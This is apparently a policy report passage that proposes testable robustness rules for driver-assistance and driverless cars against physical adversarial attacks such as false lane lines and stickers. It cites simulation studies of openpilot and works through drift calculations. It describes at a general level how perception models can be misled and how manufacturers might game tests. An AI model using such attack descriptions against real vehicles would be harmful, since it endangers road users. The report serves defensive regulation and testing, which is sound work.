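The argument that deployment saves lives is about cars that replace a human driver, and it doesn't automatically extend to Level 2 systems, which steer while a person supervises. Koopman (2023) told the US Congress in *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* that such features are a convenience and do not contribute to safety. He attributed the documented safety improvements to other technology in the same cars.

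Koopman and Widen cite an analysis by Goodall, which estimated that early users of one automation feature had an 11% higher crash rate with it on than with it off, after adjustments. Those cars could still look much safer than the average American car because they had newer safety equipment. Koopman and Widen call this a "risk subsidy". For example, automatic emergency braking makes a car safer, and automated steering then offsets part of that gain.

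The UK government, by contrast, says driver assistance has already made roads safer. The two claims are compatible, because driver assistance includes emergency braking as well as automated steering. Some patterns can trigger emergency braking needlessly, but withdrawing the feature would probably cause more deaths than it prevented.

Automated steering should be compared with driving the same car with the feature switched off. If the feature saves no lives, even one death from an attack would mean it causes more deaths than it prevents, and drivers would lose only convenience by waiting for a better version. Goodall's estimate comes from early users of a single feature, so other systems may do better. An attentive driver can also correct some of the errors an attack causes, especially those that develop slowly.

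A driverless car has no driver to correct its steering, but its potential safety benefit is larger than a steering feature's, and a ban would lose all of it. A long delay is therefore easier to justify for a steering feature with no proven safety benefit than for a driverless fleet that has far fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

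## What robustness and redundancy requirement could be written and tested?

A regulator that wants to allow self-driving cars and still address this weakness needs a rule with a clear pass-or-fail test. A duty to be "safe against foreseeable tampering" is too vague, because two laboratories could test the same car and disagree on whether it passed.

The five rules below are more precise. Their wording and numerical limits are new, but most of the ideas come from existing sources. The human parity rule adapts a proposal from software engineering, the attacker effort rule uses ratings from a security standard, and several of the process duties already exist. The rule against single deceptions is new and modelled on aviation. The rule on certified lane keeping and stop signs is also new and builds on research proofs.

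In four of the rules, a dangerous manoeuvre means leaving the lane without good reason, crossing a stop line without stopping, exceeding the speed limit by more than 10 km/h, or braking hard for no reason. The rule against single deceptions instead forbids colliding or entering an oncoming lane.

### Human parity

> If at least 95% of attentive drivers would ignore a physical change or recognise it as misleading, the change must not cause the car to make a dangerous manoeuvre.

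Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, propose the same principle for software that recognises images. To set the human reference, they asked about 2,000 people whether pictures shown for 200 milliseconds each contained a car. The researchers had altered some of the pictures in eight ways, such as adding frost or blur, and five people judged each picture. They then sorted the pictures by how much the alteration had degraded them and found the point at which people's accuracy clearly fell. They argue that, up to that point, software should do no worse on altered pictures than on the originals.

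Software passes their test only if the tester can be 95% confident that its accuracy has not dropped. When they added random noise, ResNet-50's measured accuracy fell by only 0.45 percentage points, but it failed because the true drop could have been as large as about 1.5 points. A model with no drop would fail this test about 95% of the time, so a legal version would need to allow a small drop, perhaps two points.

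Hu and colleagues tested natural changes to still pictures, but for a driving rule the panel would have to drive. Volunteers in a simulator would approach an altered sign or road without knowing which trips included a change, and the laboratory would record what they did. To show with 95% confidence that at least 95% of drivers cope, 59 volunteers would all have to respond correctly, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. If one made a mistake, the laboratory would need 93 volunteers, and the other 92 would all have to respond correctly. It would also need trips without the change for comparison, because people make mistakes on ordinary roads too.

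Signs and markings differ between countries, so each country might need its own panel. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom has proposed that manufacturers account for such differences when they explain how they apply the "competent and careful" standard. A panel's result would be a good way to do this. Manufacturers could share the cost of a panel, because its result describes the change and so applies to any car. Testers would then drive each car past the same changes on a track.

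An attacker could get round the 95% threshold by making a pattern look slightly more like a real sign. The rule might not cover the computer-generated pictures that two production cars displayed as traffic signs, because 21% of the people surveyed took the design for a normal sign. A 75% threshold would cover those pictures, but it would also require cars to withstand changes that mislead up to a quarter of drivers. Manufacturers could also train their software on the test patterns, so testers would have to keep some secret and replace them regularly.

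### Attacker effort

> No attack that scores below 20 on the attack-potential scale in ISO/SAE 21434 may cause a dangerous manoeuvre.

*Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) gives an example scale from the vehicle cybersecurity standard. Evaluators score an attack on the five factors that determine its difficulty, then add up the points. A total of 13 or less means the attack is highly feasible, 14 to 19 means medium feasibility, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

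The table applies the scale to a false lane line. The level chosen for each factor is illustrative, but the points come from the standard.

| Factor | Person who develops the pattern | Person who copies a published pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to six months: 17 | Up to a day: 0 |
| Skill | Expert: 6 | Layman: 0 |
| Knowledge | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Access | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 4 | Standard: 0 |
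| Total | 28 (very low feasibility) | 1 (high feasibility) |

The rule would therefore not cover the false line until someone published it, and would then require every car to resist it immediately. A small change in the assumptions can also change the result. If the developer needed only a month, the time score would fall from 17 to 4 and the total from 28 to 15, which is below the limit.

Breier and Hou found the same instability in attacks on a car's electronic hardware. One of their examples could receive any of the four ratings, depending on what the evaluator assumed about the attacker and about published knowledge. They note that smart card evaluators address this by rating the effort of finding an attack separately from the effort of repeating it. A road rule should do the same and base its limit on the effort of repeating an attack, because thousands of people can copy a pattern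 once someone has developed it.

A regulator could look for patterns nobody has found yet by giving an independent team a budget that matches the limit. One expert with a month, public information, specialised equipment and easy access to a road scores 15. The car fails if the expert can make it perform a dangerous manoeuvre on a track. Each major software version would need a month of expert work, a car and track time. A pass would be weaker evidence than a fail, since a more talented expert might have succeeded.

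A single total for an attacker's effort may also hide too much. Schröder and Breier (2024) concluded in *RMF*, a study of machine learning in autonomous vehicles, that no single number represents this effort and that evaluators should interpret four values separately. A rule could set a separate limit for each value, such as time or skill.

Manufacturers could avoid the rule by choosing a rating method that suits them. Two of the standard's three example methods rate every attack that needs physical access as very low in feasibility. An attacker can put a sticker on the road without access to the car, but a manufacturer might still call this a physical attack and claim the low rating.

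An honest assessment can also leave sticker attacks unaddressed. In *SoK: Security of the Image Processing Pipeline in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Kühr, Hamad and colleagues applied the standard to published attacks on vehicle cameras. Six of the attacks used stickers, printed images or other fixed objects in the scene. They rated four of these low risk and two medium, mostly because the attacks required expertise, equipment or knowledge of the system. All five physical-world attacks they rated high risk used light and needed no knowledge of the target. A rule that covered only high-risk attacks would therefore have excluded all six attacks that used fixed objects.

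### No single deception

> A false output from any one sensor, map or perception model, however long it lasts, must not cause a collision or take the car into an oncoming lane.

Testers could check this requirement by replacing the output of one part of the car with false data, such as a lane that bends the wrong way, and seeing whether the rest of the car kept it safe. They would not need to design any misleading patterns. They could run thousands of cases in simulation and repeat the worst ones on a track. The manufacturer would have to give them access to the software, and some cars would need extra hardware to pass.

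*Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to openpilot in a simulator. In one test, the software was made to overestimate the distance to the vehicle in front, as a pattern on that vehicle might cause it to do. Automatic emergency braking prevented 19% of accidents when it used the same false data, and all of the accidents when it used data from an independent sensor.

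Adding safeguards did not always help. When Chen and colleagues falsified both distance and steering, a simulated driver acting alone prevented 69% of accidents, but the driver combined with a limit on extreme commands and independent emergency braking prevented only 52%. They blame the emergency braking for overriding the driver, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the driver and the command limit prevented only 38% without emergency braking. Tests therefore need to cover the safeguards in combination.

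Aviation has a similar rule. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the maker of a large aeroplane must show that no single failure can cause a catastrophic one, meaning one that would kill several people. The maker must also show that each catastrophic failure is "extremely improbable", with a probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour.

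Nobody can establish such a low rate by driving or flying, because the 3/n rule would require 3 billion hours without a failure. Aircraft engineers instead estimate the rate from the failure rates of parts, multiplying the rates of systems that fail independently.

The calculation works for worn parts and loose connections, which fail at rates engineers can measure, but not for an attacker, who can look for one object that defeats both systems and choose when to use it. The FAA warns that a calculation alone is generally not enough and tells manufacturers to look for shared causes of failure.

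The FAA treats hacking separately. In its proposed rule, *Equipment, Systems, and Network Information Security Protection* (2024), it called its existing airworthiness rules "inadequate and inappropriate" for the cybersecurity weaknesses of connected aircraft. The proposal would require manufacturers to identify, assess and, as necessary, reduce security risks, but it sets no probability target for attacks. The FAA has imposed similar requirements through special conditions for individual aircraft since 2009. The proposal excludes physical attacks such as jamming, so it offers no direct model for a rule on stickers. The FAA had not sent a final rule for White House review by 1 June 2026, according to Chemical Facility Security News (2026).

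The ban on single failures is therefore more useful for cars than the probability target, because testers can apply it without guessing how often someone will attack. But a manufacturer could claim to meet it by calling a camera and a lidar two independent systems when one network processes both. An attacker could also fool both sensors with one object, as Cao and colleagues did with a traffic cone. Testers should include a few such objects as well as false data.

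### Certified robustness for named functions

> For lane keeping and stop signs, the manufacturer must prove that no pattern covering up to 2% of the camera image can cause a dangerous manoeuvre. The proof must hold for 99% of the regulator's test images.

The regulator would keep its images secret and run the proof software itself, so the company being tested could not easily dispute or bend the result. One method described earlier takes 2.4 seconds an image, so checking a million images on one graphics processor would take about 28 days. Lower accuracy on ordinary roads would probably be a bigger drawback than the computing time.

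No car could pass such a test today. The best result described earlier for traffic signs certified the label for 60% of images, but not what the car did next. *Certified Robust Control under Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) shows that a proof can extend further for an easier function. Its perception model estimates a range for tyre grip from images of the road, and the car sets its speed accordingly. An attacker might make a snowy road look sunny so that the car drives too fast, or do the reverse to slow it down. The proof covers the whole chain from the altered image to the car's speed and stability. However, the attack was noise added to the image, not an object on the road.

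The 2% limit would include some road markings and exclude others. Suppose a camera is 1.4 metres above the road and has the resolution of the Tesla camera described earlier, with a focal length of 1,000 pixels. A mark half a metre square and 5 metres ahead fills about 0.2% of the image. A patch as wide as the lane, stretching from 5 to 40 metres ahead, fills about 8%, which is over the limit.

If the rule covered only a single small pattern, attackers would use a larger one, several small ones or a shadow. A manufacturer could also pass a test that checks only whether stickers change the steering by using software that always steers straight ahead. The regulator would have to require good ordinary driving in the same test.

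### Process duties

> Before launch and after each major software change, a tester whom the manufacturer does not choose must try to mislead the complete car. If a misleading scene causes a dangerous manoeuvre, the company must report it within five days and correct the fault within 90. The regulator may suspend the fleet until the company does.

Parts of this requirement already exist. Japan's delegate explained at a March 2026 meeting that the UN texts depend more on such duties "than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria", according to session reports published with UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026). UN News reports that vehicles must carry a recorder that makes safety data available for oversight, and California has shown that a regulator can restrict a fleet. The compulsory attack test and the 90-day limit would be new.

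Wong and colleagues proposed a public competition in which some teams design attacks on simulated driving systems and others improve the defences. Regulators could use the results to choose test patterns. In the researchers' tests, stopping attacks worked on several systems more readily than steering attacks, so testers could keep a standard set of stopping attacks but would need time with each car to test its steering. A regulator would also have to preserve the results itself, because the driving competition the researchers based their idea on lost its historical performance records when it moved to another website in 2025.

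The main drawbacks are the testers' time and the delay. If every update first had to undergo a month of test attacks, repairs for known dangers would be delayed too, so urgent repairs would need an exemption that allows them to be released first and tested later.

A company can meet a repair deadline without fixing the problem. Waymo's cars first entered closed motorway lanes in April 2026, and the whole fleet had new software 79 days later, which would have met a 90-day limit. Three cars still entered another closure in November. The tester should therefore repeat the original situation, with variations, before the regulator closes the case.

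The five-day limit never applies if the company doesn't look for the cause of a crash, so the rule should require the company to keep video of every unexplained lane departure and let an independent investigator watch it. These duties still do little to protect the first victims of an attack that the testers failed to find.

### A false lane line on a two-way road

Suppose someone has put marks on a straight two-way road with an 80 km/h limit, and the marks lead a camera's lane software towards oncoming traffic. A panel of drivers has ignored the marks. One car is supervised. It follows lane lines with a camera and relies on its driver to notice mistakes. Another car is driverless. It has cameras, lidar and a recent map, and compares the lane it detects with the map.

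| Rule | Supervised car | Driverless car |
|---|---|---|
| Human parity | Fails, unless the driver's corrections count | Passes if the map keeps it in its lane |
| Attacker effort | Fails once the pattern is public | Passes if the published pattern doesn't work on it |
| No single deception | Fails, unless the driver counts as a second check | Passes if it also copes with an outdated map |
| Certified robustness | Fails, because no proof covers the whole function | Fails for the same reason |
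| Process duties | May launch if testers don't find the fault | May launch if testers don't find the fault |

The verdict on a supervised car depends mainly on how many accidents the driver is assumed to prevent. Chen and colleagues simulated steering errors like those that a road patch can cause, with openpilot driving at 50 mph (80 km/h). Without safeguards, the car had an accident in every run. A simulated driver prevented 78% of these accidents with a reaction time of 1 second, 48% with 2.5 seconds and 40% with 3.5 seconds.

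The simulated drivers followed fixed rules, so the percentages are only a rough guide to how real people would perform. But even the quickest simulated driver failed in more than a fifth of runs, so it would be reasonable to give the supervised car only partial credit for having a driver. A regulator could test the car with unsuspecting volunteers in a simulator and pass it only if nearly all of them kept it out of the oncoming lane.

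Emergency braking is a poor substitute for that test. Braking with an independent sensor prevented 41% of the accidents caused by steering errors, but only because the car was also speeding towards a vehicle in front, which triggered the brakes. Without that vehicle, nothing would have triggered them until an oncoming car appeared.

A map check can't distinguish a false lane from real roadworks, so testers should try the driverless car with a false lane and a correct map, and with a correct lane and an outdated map. To pass both tests, the car must either use other evidence, such as a kerb detected by lidar, or slow down and keep its position in the road until it has some.

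The process duties also work differently for the two cars. The operator of a driverless fleet can keep its cars off that road within hours of a report. A manufacturer can send new software to privately owned cars, or switch the feature off, but it doesn't choose their routes.

### Lower speeds and fewer roads

Suppose the false line leads away from the true lane at an angle of 3 degrees. The car's sideways speed is then

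u = v × sin 3°

where v is its forward speed. If the correction begins after t seconds and slows the sideways movement at b metres per second squared, the car drifts by

drift = u × t + u² / 2b

The table uses b = 3 and assumes that the car changes direction instantly. As in the earlier example, a car in the middle of its lane can move 0.85 metres sideways before it reaches the line.

| Speed | Automatic check after 0.5 seconds | Driver reacts after 1 second | Driver reacts after 2.5 seconds |
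|---|---|---|---|
| 80 km/h | 0.81 m | 1.39 m | 3.13 m |
| 50 km/h | 0.45 m | 0.81 m | 1.91 m |
| 30 km/h | 0.25 m | 0.47 m | 1.12 m |

At 80 km/h, even the quick driver would enter the oncoming lane, and the automatic check would succeed with only 4 centimetres to spare. At 50 km/h, the quick driver would barely stay in the lane, and the automatic check would have a comfortable margin. The slower driver would cross the line at all three speeds, though by much less at 30 km/h. A crash at 30 km/h would also be less severe, because the car has about one-seventh of the kinetic energy it has at 80 km/h.

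A speed limit can therefore help a car pass the test if it detects the error quickly, but it can't compensate for an inattentive driver. Ice makes correction harder. When Chen and colleagues reduced the road's grip by 75%, the share of steering accidents that a driver and basic safeguards prevented fell from 47% to 18%. Halving the grip made almost no difference.

A regulator could instead restrict the operational design domain, for example to roads with a barrier between the two directions. The same false line could then send the car into the barrier or a neighbouring lane, but not into oncoming traffic. This restriction would suit supervised steering, which many drivers use mainly on motorways, but would suit a city taxi badly, since most of its trips involve two-way streets. Limiting the taxi to 50 km/h on undivided roads and requiring a recent map survey would restrict its service less.

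Each restriction also needs its own test. A car that stays off undivided roads has to identify which road it is on, and a manufacturer could declare a narrow domain while the car still drove outside it. Testers could take the car to the edge of its declared domain and check whether it continues past it.
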